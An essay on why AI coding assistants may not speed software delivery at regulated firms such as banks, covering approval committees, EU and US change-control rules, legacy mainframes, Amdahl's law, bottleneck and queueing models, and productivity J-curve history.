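# Why AI coding tools may not make regulated companies faster: approvals, legacy systems and internal politics

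## How a software change reaches production in a regulated firm

Coding assistants are AI tools that write or edit code at a programmer's request, while coding agents carry out whole tasks with little supervision. Both can shorten the time a programmer needs to produce software, and banks, insurers and drug makers have bought them partly in the hope of getting new products to customers sooner. These are regulated enterprises, meaning large firms whose systems and changes a public authority supervises. In such a firm, writing code is one step in a long process, and managers and researchers disagree about how much faster the whole process becomes when that step speeds up.

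The claim under examination is that in regulated enterprises, approvals, legacy systems and internal politics determine how quickly new software reaches customers, and the speed of writing code matters little. If so, coding assistants can make programmers much faster while customers wait about as long as before.

A legacy system is an old system still in essential use that is hard to change because its technology, documentation or experts are scarce. "Faster" can describe a programmer, a team or a whole firm. A programmer's speed is how quickly they finish a coding task. A team's throughput is the number of changes it finishes per unit of time. Organisational velocity is how soon and how often a whole firm turns a decision into working software in customers' hands. If a programmer starts doing three days' work in one, the team's throughput rises only if colleagues can review and test the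 extra code. Customers see no difference until the finished changes go live.

Two other common measures are lead time and change failure rate. Lead time is how long a change takes to reach production, the live systems that customers use. It can be counted from the original request or from the first commit, when a programmer first saves code for the change to the team's shared store, and the choice makes a large difference. Change failure rate is the share of production changes that cause an incident or that the firm has to undo. The UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Implementing Technology Change* (2021) reports a similar measure for a sample of financial firms that made over a million changes in 2019, of which 1.6% led to an incident.

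### One change, from request to customer

In this invented example, a bank's business customers want a new box in the online payment form where they can type the purpose of a payment. The durations below are also invented, but chosen to be plausible for a large bank.

A product manager in business banking spends a day writing the case for the new field. A committee of senior managers allocates the money at quarterly meetings, and the next one is five weeks away. The field also has to compete for that money with work the bank has to do. Firms in the FCA's review spent the largest share of their change resources on maintenance and on regulatory and legal requirements.

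Once the committee agrees, a business analyst works out what the field must do, including how many characters a customer may type, whether the fraud-screening system should read the text, and how long the bank must keep it. The analyst has to ask payments operations, the fraud team and compliance. This takes about four days of work spread over three weeks, and the analyst spends the rest of the time waiting for replies.

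The change then goes to architecture review, where a forum of senior engineers checks which systems it touches and whether the design follows the bank's standards. Preparing the design takes half a day, but the team waits two weeks because the forum meets every other week and its agenda is full. The engineers find that the text must travel from the web form through a payment service and the fraud screen into the core payment system, a mainframe program several decades old. Its records have a fixed layout, and somebody who knows that layout has to find room for the new field. Most financial firms would meet a similar problem somewhere, since over 90% of those in the FCA's review relied on some legacy technology.

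The change waits another week while the development team finishes its current work. A programmer then writes the code in three days, with help from a mainframe specialist. Nearly all of those three days are spent working rather than waiting, and this is the step where a coding assistant helps most directly.

The programmer now opens a pull request, a proposed code change that a colleague reviews before it joins the main code. The review takes an hour, but the colleague doesn't start it for two days.

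Testing takes three weeks, though perhaps only four days of that are spent working. Automated tests of the web form run in minutes, but testing the whole chain requires a shared copy of the mainframe environment, which another project has booked. Testers then check by hand that old payment types still go through. The FCA found firms "heavily reliant on manual testing and peer review", and firms told it that dependence on other projects was the most consistent risk factor in their high-risk projects.

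A security engineer reviews the results of automated scans, and a compliance officer considers what happens when customers type personal details into a free-text box. The two reviews take one day of work in total, spread over a week.

After that the change goes to the change advisory board, a committee outside the development team that approves changes before they go live. Firms commonly sort changes by risk, and usually only major changes, those judged high in risk or impact, need the board's approval. The invented bank classes anything that touches core payments as major. The board meets weekly and spends a few minutes on the new field, basing its decision on a change ticket that describes the change, the test results and the plan for undoing it.

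Someone has to write that ticket, and the paperwork can be a lot of work. In *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking*, an article on Team Topologies, a site about organising software teams, Gus Paul of Morgan Stanley describes an engineer who wrote down everything it took to get one line of code into production. The engineer counted three task-tracker entries, a change ticket and 81 steps of paperwork. This is one engineer's tally, and the article's co-author Mike Long runs a company that sells tools for tracking software changes. Still, some of the time that looks like waiting is administrative work by programmers, which a tool for writing code does not obviously reduce.

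The approved change then waits two weeks for the release window. The bank changes its core systems on one weekend a month, when few customers are paying bills and staff can undo a bad release before Monday. Most firms in the FCA's review made such changes between once a month and once a quarter, often with weekend work. Release engineers install the change on Saturday night, and operations staff watch error rates and payment volumes for some days afterwards. Customers can already use the field by then, so monitoring adds no delay unless something goes wrong.

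The change has taken nineteen weeks from the request, but only eight from the first commit. A bank that measures from the first commit would miss the other eleven weeks, when the change sat with committees and analysts. Hands-on work took about fourteen of the ninety-five working days. Coding took three of those, so cutting it to one day would by itself save two days. These numbers are made up, so they aren't evidence. But when the FCA asked board members how long an innovative idea that depended on IT would take to approve, build and put in front of users, most answered six to twelve months. An innovative idea is a bigger change than a form field, and the answers predate today's coding assistants, but they suggest that nineteen weeks is not an exaggeration.

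### What the rules demand

Some of these steps are legally required, while others are the bank's own habits, which it can drop whenever it likes.

The main rules on software changes for financial firms in the EU are in the Digital Operational Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2022/2554, which covers technology risk at banks, insurers, trading venues and many other kinds of firm. Article 9(4)(e) requires these firms to have documented procedures ensuring that all changes to their systems, even to a small form field, are "recorded, tested, assessed, approved, implemented and verified in a controlled manner". But the procedures are based on a risk assessment, and under Article 4 firms apply the rules in proportion to their size, risk profile and complexity, so a bank may check a form field more lightly than a new ledger. Managers must approve the change-management process, but Article 9 does not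 require them to approve each change.

Article 17 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1774* (2024) contains the rule most directly relevant to speed. Firms need mechanisms that keep the functions approving a change independent of those requesting and implementing it. This is a form of segregation of duties, the rule that nobody may both make and approve the same change. According to the preamble, this separation is meant to prevent conflicts of interest and ensure that somebody judges each change objectively.

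Peer review can satisfy segregation of duties if the development platform records the comments and approvals, according to Google's DORA research programme, which surveys software delivery each year and is unrelated to the EU act of the same initials. On that view, a pull request is already enough. But the Commission referred to separate functions, so a cautious compliance department could conclude that a reviewer on the programmer's own team is not independent enough. The law does not require a committee under either reading. Article 17 also lets a firm document, assess and approve emergency changes after they go live, provided it has adequate safeguards.

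The act defines a legacy system more narrowly than everyday usage does, as one that has reached the end of its life, is unsuitable for upgrades or fixes, or is no longer supported by its supplier. The bank's mainframe might not count if its maker still supports it, even if every programmer who works on it calls it legacy. If a system meets the definition, the bank must carry out a specific risk assessment of it at least once a year, and again before and after connecting new technology to it.

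American law affects software changes more indirectly. Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires listed companies to include an assessment of their internal controls over financial reporting in their annual reports. Outside auditors must attest to that assessment, except at smaller companies. The section does not mention software changes, but it applies to them because accounts depend on programs, and someone who can alter a program unnoticed can alter the accounts.

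The US securities regulator, the SEC, kept this link fairly narrow in its guidance to management. Companies need to evaluate only the general IT controls that their other financial-reporting controls depend on. The SEC gives "program changes" as an example of an area that might be relevant, but warns that it may not apply in every case. Companies don't need to evaluate controls that mainly concern the efficiency of operations. So the code that posts payments to the bank's ledger is very probably in scope, while a field for entering a payment's purpose may not be, unless it shares a program with the posting code.

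The PCAOB's *AS 2201*, the US standard for auditing internal controls, allows auditors to rely on an automated control without repeating the previous year's specific tests if they find controls over program changes effective and verify that the automated control has not changed since it was last tested. Strong change control therefore reduces audit work, which gives finance departments a reason to want it beyond legal compliance.

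These American duties may shrink for some companies. In May 2026 the SEC proposed requiring an auditor's attestation only from its largest class of listed company and raising the threshold for that class from $700 million to $2 billion, according to the law firm King & Spalding's *SEC Proposes Reforms to Registered Offering Framework and Public Company Reporting Requirements* (2026). Most big banks and insurers would stay above the threshold. Management's duty to assess controls would not change for any company, according to the accounting firm Frazier & Deeter's *SOX 404(b) Changes*.

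Health regulation centres on validation, which means showing with evidence that software reliably does what the firm uses it for. Makers of medical devices in the United States must validate software that they use in production or in their quality management system, but the method is largely open. *Computer Software Assurance for Production and Quality Management System Software* (2026), non-binding guidance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), recommends that the burden of validation be no more than the risk calls for. Manufacturers may use unscripted testing and draw on their suppliers' validation work. A separate FDA rule on electronic records, in the eCFR's *Controls for closed systems*, also requires validation to ensure "accuracy, reliability, consistent intended performance".

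A device maker that adds a field to its system for logging defective products must be able to show that the system still works for that purpose, but a low-risk field does not need extensive scripted tests. An AI tool that writes and runs tests of production software would probably need validating too, because the FDA counts software that automates such testing as supporting production, which brings it within the validation requirement.

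### Where the law stops and the firm's own policy starts

The table lists the European duties alongside the invented bank's arrangements. Article numbers refer to the Commission's detailed rules, unless marked "act", which means the EU resilience act.

| Step | Legal duty | The bank's own arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Funding | Plan and risk assessment for projects; reports to the management body where critical functions are involved (Art. 15) | Committee that meets quarterly |
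| Requirements | Approval by the business function and the system's owner (Art. 16) | Consultation of three departments, one after another |
| Architecture review | Risk assessment of major changes (act, Art. 8); check of the effect on existing security measures (Art. 17) | Forum that meets every two weeks |
| Peer review | Source code review with static and dynamic testing (Art. 16) | Reading by a colleague on the same team |
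| Testing | Tests in proportion to how critical the system is; as a rule, no identifiable customer data in test systems (Art. 16) | Manual checks in one shared environment |
| Security and compliance | Verification that the change meets security requirements (Art. 17) | Separate sign-off by a compliance officer |
| Approval | Approver independent of those who request and implement the change (Art. 17) | Weekly change advisory board |
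| Release | Documented timeline and a procedure for undoing the change (Art. 17) | One weekend a month |
| Monitoring | Verification of the change (act, Art. 9); mechanisms to detect anomalies (act, Art. 10) | Several days' watch by operations staff |

Funding, architecture review, the advisory board and the release window, all in the table's right-hand column, are the steps that wait for scheduled dates. They account for ten of the bank's nineteen weeks, and none of the articles in the table sets a meeting schedule or a release date. In principle, the bank could have an independent approver review each change on the day it is ready. Whether that would be wise depends on how many bad changes the committees stop.

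However, the bank may not be able to drop all of its own rules quickly. The monthly window may exist because the mainframe is awkward to change while customers are using it. A company's own policy can also acquire legal weight. Under the SEC's guidance, management must judge whether each control it relies on for financial reporting is "operating as designed", and must evaluate the deficiency if it is not. If the bank has named the weekly board's approval as one of those controls, a team that skips the board causes a control failure, even though no statute mentions the board. The bank can replace the control with a quicker one, but its managers must design and document the replacement and gather evidence that it works.

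## The view that approvals, legacy systems and politics set the pace

In the invented bank, writing code took three of the ninety-five working days between request and release. Many software practitioners consider that proportion typical and think it explains why coding assistants change so little at large firms. They make two claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that coding takes up so little of the lead time that speeding it up barely helps. The second is that a later step, such as review, limits throughput because it can handle only so many changes, so extra code piles up in front of it. A firm can have a long lead time and still have enough review capacity, in which case faster coding helps more than the usual argument implies.

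### Who holds the view

Pedro Tavares stated this view in the title of his essay, "Writing Code Was Never the Bottleneck", and others have repeated the phrase since mid-2025. His list of bottlenecks, quoted in seanmcp's *Writing code was never the bottleneck in software engineering*, includes code review, testing, debugging, mentoring and "the human overhead of coordination and communication". Hoizey (2025), in *Writing Code Was Never The Bottleneck*, highlights the essay's argument that language models push the cost of adding software towards zero, while the cost of understanding, testing and trusting it is "higher than ever".

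Andrew Murphy, a former engineering manager who now trains technical leaders, blames slow delivery on the organisation as a whole. In *If you thought the speed of writing code was your problem*, Murphy estimates that coding is "maybe 20%" of a feature's journey, and the rest is queues for review, testing, security checks, sign-offs and a release slot. Murphy has watched features that took an afternoon to code take two months to reach production. Other examples include an architect with a two-week backlog who had to approve every significant design, and a planning process that took six weeks and ran once a quarter.

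In *Every layer of review makes you 10x slower* (2026), Avery Pennarun, chief executive of the networking company Tailscale, offers the rule of thumb that each layer of approval makes work about ten times slower. A simple bug fix takes thirty minutes to code. Getting a colleague to review it takes five hours, getting a design past the architects takes about a week, and getting onto another team's calendar takes a quarter. Almost all of the extra time is waiting. If an AI tool writes the fix in three minutes, the review still takes five hours.

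Engineers who build with AI every day also hold this view. Two software builders write in an article for the technology publisher O'Reilly that design reviews, compliance and release processes were among the things that held up shipping, and that writing first drafts never did. *Towards an AI Software Factory for Data Systems* (2026), written from inside a large organisation, reports that even a tenfold improvement in coding productivity brings only modest end-to-end gains. The software company Atlassian makes the same argument about sign-offs and risk checks, though it sells tools for coordinating teams and so has an interest in the conclusion.

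Most of these claims rest on experience rather than measurement. Pennarun concedes that the tenfold rule has no theoretical basis, and Murphy's 20% figure is an impression. None of these writers is writing specifically about banks or drug makers. The argument for expecting regulated firms to be even slower comes from "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor.

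Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish inventing AI methods, building products with them, and adopting those products. They argue that adoption can go no faster than people, organisations and institutions change, and that it is slowest where mistakes are dangerous, because users and regulators want evidence that a system works outside the laboratory. They cite a tool for predicting sepsis that performed well in its maker's tests but missed about two-thirds of cases in hospitals. They also note that factory owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came decades later, after owners redesigned their factories around many small motors.

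Their argument supports the view only indirectly, because it mainly concerns AI that makes or informs consequential decisions, such as a diagnosis. A coding assistant helps a programmer write something ordinary, such as a payment form, which people then check. A bank can give its programmers such a tool in a few weeks. The history of electric motors is closer to the bank's position. A bank that buys coding assistants but keeps its quarterly funding round and monthly release weekend is like a factory that replaced its engine but kept its old layout.

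The word "never" in the slogan is too strong. Armin Ronacher, a well-known open-source programmer, disputes it in *The Final Bottleneck* (2026). He says that writing code was historically slower than reviewing it, and that people felt otherwise because reviews sat in queues. The O'Reilly article includes a similar account from Fiona Fung, a director of engineering at Anthropic. She said in June 2026 that writing code rarely slowed her team down any more and that verification, code review and security had become the bottlenecks, which suggests that coding used to be one.

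People who hold this view also disagree about what the limit is, so a manager who accepts that coding is not the problem still has to find out what is. Murphy points to the org chart, and Tavares to review and coordination. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (Farrag, 2026), a review of 67 sources, points to a lack of precise specifications.

### How much faster coding can shorten lead time

A short formula gives the most that faster coding can do for lead time. Call the total lead time T and coding's share of it f. Coding then takes fT, and everything else takes (1 − f)T. If programmers code s times as fast and nothing else changes, coding takes fT/s, and the new lead time is (1 − f)T + fT/s. Dividing the old lead time by the new one cancels T and gives the speed-up:

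speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

This is Amdahl's law, named after the computer scientist Gene Amdahl, who made the argument in 1967 about running programs on many processors. If coding is 10% of lead time and programmers become twice as fast, a 100-day wait falls to 95 days, a speed-up of 1/0.95, or about 5%. If coding becomes instantaneous, the term f/s disappears and the wait falls to 90 days, a speed-up of 1/0.9, or about 11%. The table applies the formula to some of the shares mentioned so far.

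| Case | Coding's share of lead time | Gain if coding is twice as fast | Gain if coding takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented bank, from the request | 3% | 2% | 3% |
| Invented bank, from the first commit | 7.5% | 4% | 8% |
| Pennarun's bug fix and its review | 9% | 5% | 10% |
| Murphy's estimate | 20% | 11% | 25% |

The two rows for the bank differ only in when timing starts, so a vendor that measures from the first commit can truthfully report more than twice the improvement a customer would notice.

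Waiting slows the work more than coding does. If AI did all of the roughly fourteen days of hands-on work on the payment field instantly, but every meeting and queue stayed the same, the field would still take eighty-one working days, or about sixteen weeks instead of nineteen.

However, this view is strongest for small changes. If a new ledger system needs a year of programming, coding might take up half the lead time. Doubling the speed of coding would then raise overall delivery speed by a third, and instant coding would double it. A firm whose customers are mostly waiting for big replacements has more to gain than one whose customers are waiting for small changes such as new form fields.

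The formula also assumes that the steps follow one another and that a day saved in one is a day saved overall. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), which applies the formula to AI in chip design, points out that real workflows are not serial, and that finishing work faster doesn't help if it was already waiting for a fixed review slot. The bank's monthly release works the same way. If release weekends are twenty working days apart, a change finished two days earlier usually waits two days longer for release. About one change in ten would catch an earlier release and reach customers a month sooner. The average saving over many changes is still two days, but most changes would reach customers no sooner.

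The formula can also understate the gain. The bank's payment field waited a week before anyone coded it, because the programmers were finishing other work. If they finished that work faster, the wait would shrink too, even though it isn't counted as coding time. Adding that week to the three days of coding raises the share from 3% to 8%.

### The theory of constraints

Explaining throughput takes a different theory, which Murphy and others borrow from manufacturing. In *The Goal* (Goldratt and Cox, 1984), a novel about a failing factory, a physicist called Jonah teaches a plant manager that a bottleneck is a resource whose capacity is no greater than the demand on it. The bottleneck limits the output of the whole plant, so an hour lost there is lost to the entire plant, and saving an hour anywhere else adds nothing to output. In the introduction, Goldratt hoped that readers would see the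 same principles at work in banks and insurance companies.

Blackstone (2001), in *Theory of constraints*, a journal review, gives the example of a line of six workstations that can make 15, 12, 18, 10, 14 and 15 items an hour, when customers would buy 12. The line produces 10, the rate of the fourth station. Doubling the first station's speed would not raise output, and if that station ran constantly, half-finished items would pile up faster. Even at its original speed, the first station should be idle a third of the time, and a manager who judges it by how busy it is will get more stock and no more sales. A bank that rewards its programmers for the number of pull requests they open makes the same mistake if its reviewers are already fully occupied.

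The theory comes with a five-step routine. Managers identify the constraint, get as much output from it as they can without adding capacity, and adjust every other step to support it. If that isn't enough, they add capacity there. Then they start again, because another step will have become the constraint. In Blackstone's line, adding a machine at the fourth station would soon make the second station the constraint, since it can make only 12 an hour.

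An episode in the novel shows how a factory can make each part faster and still produce fewer parts an hour. The factory has bought a machine that does in ten minutes the work that used to take fourteen minutes across three machines. But that single machine replaced ten older ones. On the novel's figures, the old machines together could finish about 37 parts an hour, and the new one finishes six.

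The novel's advice also applies to code review. Jonah has the plant move its quality inspection ahead of the bottleneck, so that it doesn't use scarce machine time on parts that are already defective. In a bank where senior reviewers are the bottleneck, an AI tool that finds faults before a pull request reaches those reviewers would raise the output of the whole process, even if it wrote no code faster. The practitioners who dismiss coding assistants are mostly thinking of tools that give reviewers more work.

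Murphy follows the theory in writing that every system has "exactly one constraint", but a constraint need not be a busy person or machine. Goldratt's definition, as Blackstone quotes it, covers anything that limits a system's performance relative to its goal, including a company policy or a lack of customers. Jonah remarks that most factories have no bottleneck, only a great deal of spare capacity. At some of the steps that make a bank slow, staff may likewise be able to handle more work while everyone waits for a scheduled date.

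Goldratt did not regard such limits as permanent. In a later talk, *The Reason for Technology*, he argued that technology brings a benefit only if it diminishes a limitation, and that organisations have built up rules to cope with the limitations they used to have. Those rules have to change as well. A quarterly committee that rations programmers' time makes sense when that time is scarce, but may survive by habit when it is not.

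### Bottlenecks and delays

A bottleneck limits how many changes get through. A delay is a step that only makes each change wait. Little's law, a result from queueing theory that the operations researcher John Little proved in 1961, connects the two:

work in progress = throughput × lead time

All three are long-run averages, and the law holds no matter what order people take up the work in, as long as the amount of unfinished work does not keep growing. If the bank finishes eight changes a week and each takes nineteen weeks, it has 152 changes under way on average.

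Suppose coding assistants raise the number of finished changes to twelve a week, and every later step can handle the extra work. Each change still waits for the same meetings and the same release weekend, so lead time stays at about nineteen weeks. By Little's law, about 228 changes are in progress at any time. Customers wait as long as before for each feature, but they receive 50% more features each year.

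The simple version of the claim often misses the difference between overloaded staff and long waits. Murphy warns of firms "producing more code and shipping less software", which can happen when the extra code reaches reviewers or testers who are already overloaded. Long waits alone do not cause it. If the next release weekend is two weeks away, thirty changes wait no longer for it than ten would.

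An approval step that only delays changes at low volume can become a bottleneck when volume rises. Suppose the bank's change advisory board meets for an hour a week and spends five minutes on each change, so it can approve twelve a week. If programmers submit eight a week, the board delays each change by a few days but doesn't limit the bank's output. If faster programmers start submitting fifteen, three are left over every week. After ten weeks, the backlog of thirty adds two and a half weeks to every new change, and the board now limits output even though the approval rule hasn't changed.

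| Step in the invented bank | What limits it | Effect of more code arriving |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture forum | Room on an agenda that is already full | Longer queue if the extra code needs design approval |
| Peer review | Colleagues' hours | Longer queue unless reviewers gain time |
| Shared mainframe test environment | One project at a time | Longer queue |
| Change advisory board | The weekly date, until the agenda fills | None at first, then a growing queue |
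| Monthly release | The date, until the night is too short for all the changes | None until then |

The legacy mainframe is mostly a problem of shortage, since there is one test environment and few specialists know the record layout. Approvals are more often a problem of delay. Internal politics can be either, depending on whether a decision is waiting for a set date or for a senior manager who has too many decisions to make.

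In *The Goal*, a plant's managers find the bottleneck by looking for the largest pile of unfinished work. That test can mislead a bank, because changes pile up before every scheduled meeting or release even when no one is overworked. A better test is whether each meeting or release clears its pile. If it does, the bank has a delay and could shorten lead time by meeting more often. If the pile is larger after every meeting, the bank has a bottleneck and needs more capacity or less incoming work. Measured results vary. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) reports that one company doubled its throughput, while research described by MIT Sloan found far larger gains in coding activity than in releases.

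### What happens when reviewers are busy

Review sits between a pure delay and a hard limit. Reviewers may have enough hours on average and still have a queue, because work arrives unevenly and some of it takes much longer than the rest. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, model this with a single team that handles tasks one at a time. Tasks arrive at random, at an average rate of λ an hour. Each needs some amount of human attention, m hours on average, and the team supplies C hours of attention per hour. The average wait before the team starts on a task is:

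wait = ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + c²)/2 × m/C

The first term measures congestion. In it, ρ = λm/C is the share of time the team is busy. The term is 1.5 when the team is busy 60% of the time, 9 at 90%, and 19 at 95%, so it rises much faster as the team runs out of spare time.

The second term measures unevenness using the squared coefficient of variation, c², which is the variance of task times divided by the square of their average. It is zero if all tasks take equally long and rises when a few take very long. Unevenness lengthens the queue because one long task holds up every task behind it. The third term is the team's average time per task.

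In Bartolucci and Vivo's model of AI-assisted tasks, the AI tool produces a draft with almost no human effort, a person spends r hours reviewing it, and occasionally an error gets past the reviewer and has to be fixed later. Most tasks become shorter, but a few become much longer.

In a hypothetical team with a capacity of 1, a task done by hand takes 1 hour on average, and c² (the variance of task times divided by the square of their mean) is 0.5. With AI, every task needs half an hour of review, and 5% of tasks come back with six hours of rework. The average falls to 0.5 + 0.05 × 6 = 0.8 hours, a saving of 20%. But c² rises to about 2.67, because 95% of tasks now take half an hour and the other 5% take six and a half hours.

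| Route and arrival rate | Share of time busy | Congestion term | Unevenness term | Average task (hours) | Average wait (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By hand, 0.6 an hour | 60% | 1.50 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.13 |
| With AI, 0.6 an hour | 48% | 0.92 | 1.84 | 0.8 | 1.36 |
| By hand, 0.9 an hour | 90% | 9.00 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 6.75 |
| With AI, 0.9 an hour | 72% | 2.57 | 1.84 | 0.8 | 3.78 |

At 0.6 tasks an hour, the team already had time to spare, so saving more of it does little, and the occasional long repair makes the average wait about a fifth longer. At 0.9, the team was close to its limit, and the time saved cuts the average wait almost by half. The average wait is the same on both routes at about 0.74 tasks an hour. With the time spent on the task itself included, the average at 0.6 rises only from 2.13 hours to 2.16, while the gain at 0.9 remains large.

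This weakens the simple claim, because here AI helps most where human attention is scarcest, provided that review and rework together take less time than doing the task by hand. The team's maximum output also rises, from 1 task an hour to 1.25. The danger is greater for a team with slack and a tool whose rare mistakes are expensive, which fairly describes some specialist groups in a bank.

The results depend heavily on how many tasks need rework. If 10% of tasks came back instead of 5%, the average time with AI would be 1.1 hours, longer than working by hand, and no arrival rate would make the tool worthwhile. A firm that doesn't count the repairs will overestimate the tool's benefit. Bartolucci and Vivo warn that an AI tool will look better than it is when customers, auditors or another team have to deal with its errors.

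Their model also suggests that busy reviewers will check less. Reviewers weigh the chance that a draft is wrong against the delay to everyone else, and skip drafts whose chance of error is below a threshold. The threshold rises with congestion and falls when errors do more harm or reviewers find them more quickly. In one of the paper's illustrations, the threshold rises from about an 11% chance of error to 33% as riskier drafts become more common. Murphy describes the same behaviour from experience, with colleagues approving pull requests they have not really read. A bank can require a reviewer's name on every change, but the name doesn't show how carefully the reviewer looked.

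Among other simplifications, the model has a single pool of people, so an hour that AI saves on drafting can go to reviewing. This matters more in a regulated firm, where segregation of duties can require approvers to come from a separate function. Programmers then can't use the saved time for approvals, so coding could become much faster while the approvers' workload only grows. Bartolucci and Vivo regard separate junior and senior tiers as one of the most important extensions to the model.

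The model leaves out scheduled meetings and approvals that happen one after another, so it applies to the reviewers' queue but not to the bank's nineteen weeks. It treats rework as part of the original task, although a real defect may surface months later. It also holds the tool's error rate fixed, but AI tools have been improving quickly. Fewer escaped errors would shorten the queue by reducing both the average task time and the variation in task times.

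The example also assumes a fixed number of tasks, but AI is likely to raise that number by making code easier to produce. If the team goes from 0.6 tasks an hour by hand to 0.9 with AI, it delivers 50% more, but the average wait rises from 1.13 hours to 3.78. Managers who count finished changes would be pleased, even though people would be waiting longer for changes.

*How AI Changes DevOps Performance* (2026) simulates software teams with limited capacity for review and deployment. When teams have little spare review capacity, the extra code from AI tools waits in queues, and once review is saturated, lead times reach at least five times their starting level. Teams with spare capacity and frequent releases get shorter lead times from the same volume of code. The size of these effects depends on the numbers put into the simulation, but their direction follows from the structure of the process.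 By that reasoning, a bank with full review queues and one release a month should expect to gain the least from faster coding.

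## The view that firms will reorganise and AI will take over the slow steps

That forecast assumes the bank keeps reviewing, testing and releasing software as it does now. Some economists expect firms to reorganise around AI, slowly and at some cost, and they think small gains are normal in the early years of a major technology. Many engineers and tool makers expect AI to take over the reviewing, testing and paperwork, which would shorten the queues even if the organisation barely changed.

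### Electric motors and computers

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Stand-Up Economist's *Solow's computer age quote* traces the line to a New York Times book review. American firms had been buying computers for decades while productivity growth slowed. The puzzle ended when growth picked up in the late 1990s. *New Economy Briefing* calls Solow's paradox obsolete and says he admitted this in 2000.

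The economic historian Paul David explained the delay by comparing computers with electric motors. In *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, David (2000) argues that such a technology needs new plant, skills and forms of organisation, which typically take "decades, rather than years" to put in place. Edison opened central power stations in London and New York in 1882. According to Atack and Bateman's *Power in manufacturing*, electric motors made up about 5% of the horsepower in American factories in 1899, 25% in 1909, 55% in 1919 and 82% in 1929.

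According to David and Wright (1999) in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, replacing factories built for water and steam power was unprofitable because they still worked. Long overhead shafts and belts drove the machines in those factories. *Historical perspective on the value of electricity in American manufacturing* describes how owners first used one large motor to turn the old shafts, then gave each group of machines its own motor and a shorter shaft, and finally put a motor on every machine and removed the shafts.

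Only that last arrangement let owners place machines in the order the work was done, usually on one floor, and change one department without stopping the whole plant. The bank's monthly release weekend is like the old overhead shaft because every team has to wait for the same shutdown.

For about three decades before 1919, American manufacturing output grew by less than 1% a year relative to the labour and capital used. Between 1919 and 1929 it grew by more than 5% a year, and growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main industry groups. Besides electricity, David and Wright credit cheaper power, strong investment and the end of mass immigration, which had pushed up wages and changed how firms hired and kept workers.

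In a 1990 article that Pethokoukis (2023) quotes in *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT*, David wrote that the new factory layouts also required experienced architects and engineers, who learned by working out the details in many different plants. A bank that wants to approve changes continuously likewise needs compliance officers and auditors who have done it before, and few have.

### The productivity J-curve

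*The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) presents a model of this history. A general purpose technology, one used across the whole economy, yields gains only after complementary investment in the new processes, skills and organisation it needs. Accounts record the wages of the people doing this work but mostly leave out the value of what they build. Measured productivity therefore dips at first and later rises above its old level, in a J shape.

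Suppose the invented bank has 100 engineers who each finish ten changes a year, and it then takes some of them off normal work to build automated tests and redesign the approval process.

| Year | Engineers finishing changes | Engineers building tests and processes | Changes per engineer on normal work | Total changes | Changes per engineer employed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 10 | 1,000 | 10.0 |
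| 1 | 80 | 20 | 10 | 800 | 8.0 |
| 2 | 90 | 10 | 11 | 990 | 9.9 |
| 3 | 100 | 0 | 13 | 1,300 | 13.0 |

In year 1 measured productivity falls by 20%, because the measure leaves out what the twenty engineers have built. If the bank valued that work at the 200 changes they would otherwise have finished, its output would still be 1,000. In year 3 the measure overstates productivity. It credits all 1,300 changes to the 100 engineers, who are also using tests and processes that took as much work to build as 300 changes. If a manager cancels the programme after year 2, the bank has given up 210 changes for nothing. With one more year it would have been 90 ahead.

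Brynjolfsson and colleagues used share prices to estimate the hidden assets. When a firm's market value rises by more than its recorded investment, they attribute the difference to assets missing from the books. After adjusting mainly for hidden assets tied to software and computer hardware, they put American productivity 11.3% above the official level at the end of 2004 and 15.9% above it at the end of 2017. Writing years before today's coding assistants, they found the effects of AI "small but growing".

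The model explains why a lag can be normal, but it can't show that any particular lag will end. A flat year looks the same in a bank that is rebuilding its release process as in one that has only bought licences, but only the first is making the investment the J-curve depends on. David made a similar point about whole economies, warning that some of the money goes into approaches that firms later abandon.

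Google's DORA research programme applied the J-curve to coding tools in *The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026). In the economists' version, much of the dip is an accounting error, but Google expects teams to lose real capacity for a while. This is because programmers need time to learn the tools and to check generated code (the "verification tax"), and because testing and change approval have to expand to handle more code.

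Google expects this dip but has not measured it. The report's sample calculation assumes that 500 technical staff, costing $176,000 each a year, lose 15% of their productivity for three months, which comes to $3.3 million. Tools and training cost another $5.1 million. The calculation puts the first-year return at $11.6 million, 39% more than the total cost.

The result depends heavily on how long the dip lasts. Each extra month costs $1.1 million, so on the same figures a dip of about six months would leave the firm only breaking even in the first year. A firm with slow approvals could easily take that long to change them. Google, which sells AI tools and consulting, considers a payback period of 12 to 18 months acceptable for large firms with heavy governance, compared with six to nine months for agile teams.

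About $11 million of the return is the value of programmers' saved time. Extra features add just under $1 million and more frequent failures subtract $344,000, because the example has deployments rising only from 50 to 56 a year and the change failure rate rising from 5% to 6%. Even in this favourable example, the firm's customers get only a little more.

The programme's 2025 survey gives mixed evidence of an upturn. TechTarget reported that teams that used AI more delivered slightly more changes, unlike the year before, though the programme also changed how it measured the effect. Their releases were also less stable, which Google treats as part of the temporary dip. The verification tax is a bigger problem for the theory, because Google counts it both as part of the temporary dip and as a continuing cost. If people must check every AI-written change for as long as the bank uses the tools,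 that part of the dip never ends. The J-curve is much more plausible if AI can do some of the checking.

### Handing the slow steps to AI

Much of the work between finished code and release is reading, comparing and writing things down. Tooke and Coull (2025), in *Faster Code, Slower Delivery*, list forms, screenshots, tickets, change records and board meetings among the things that delay finished code in regulated enterprises. They write for Kosli, which sells compliance automation to banks. They add that when every change carries the same overhead, faster programmers pack more changes into each release, which makes releases riskier and harder to undo.

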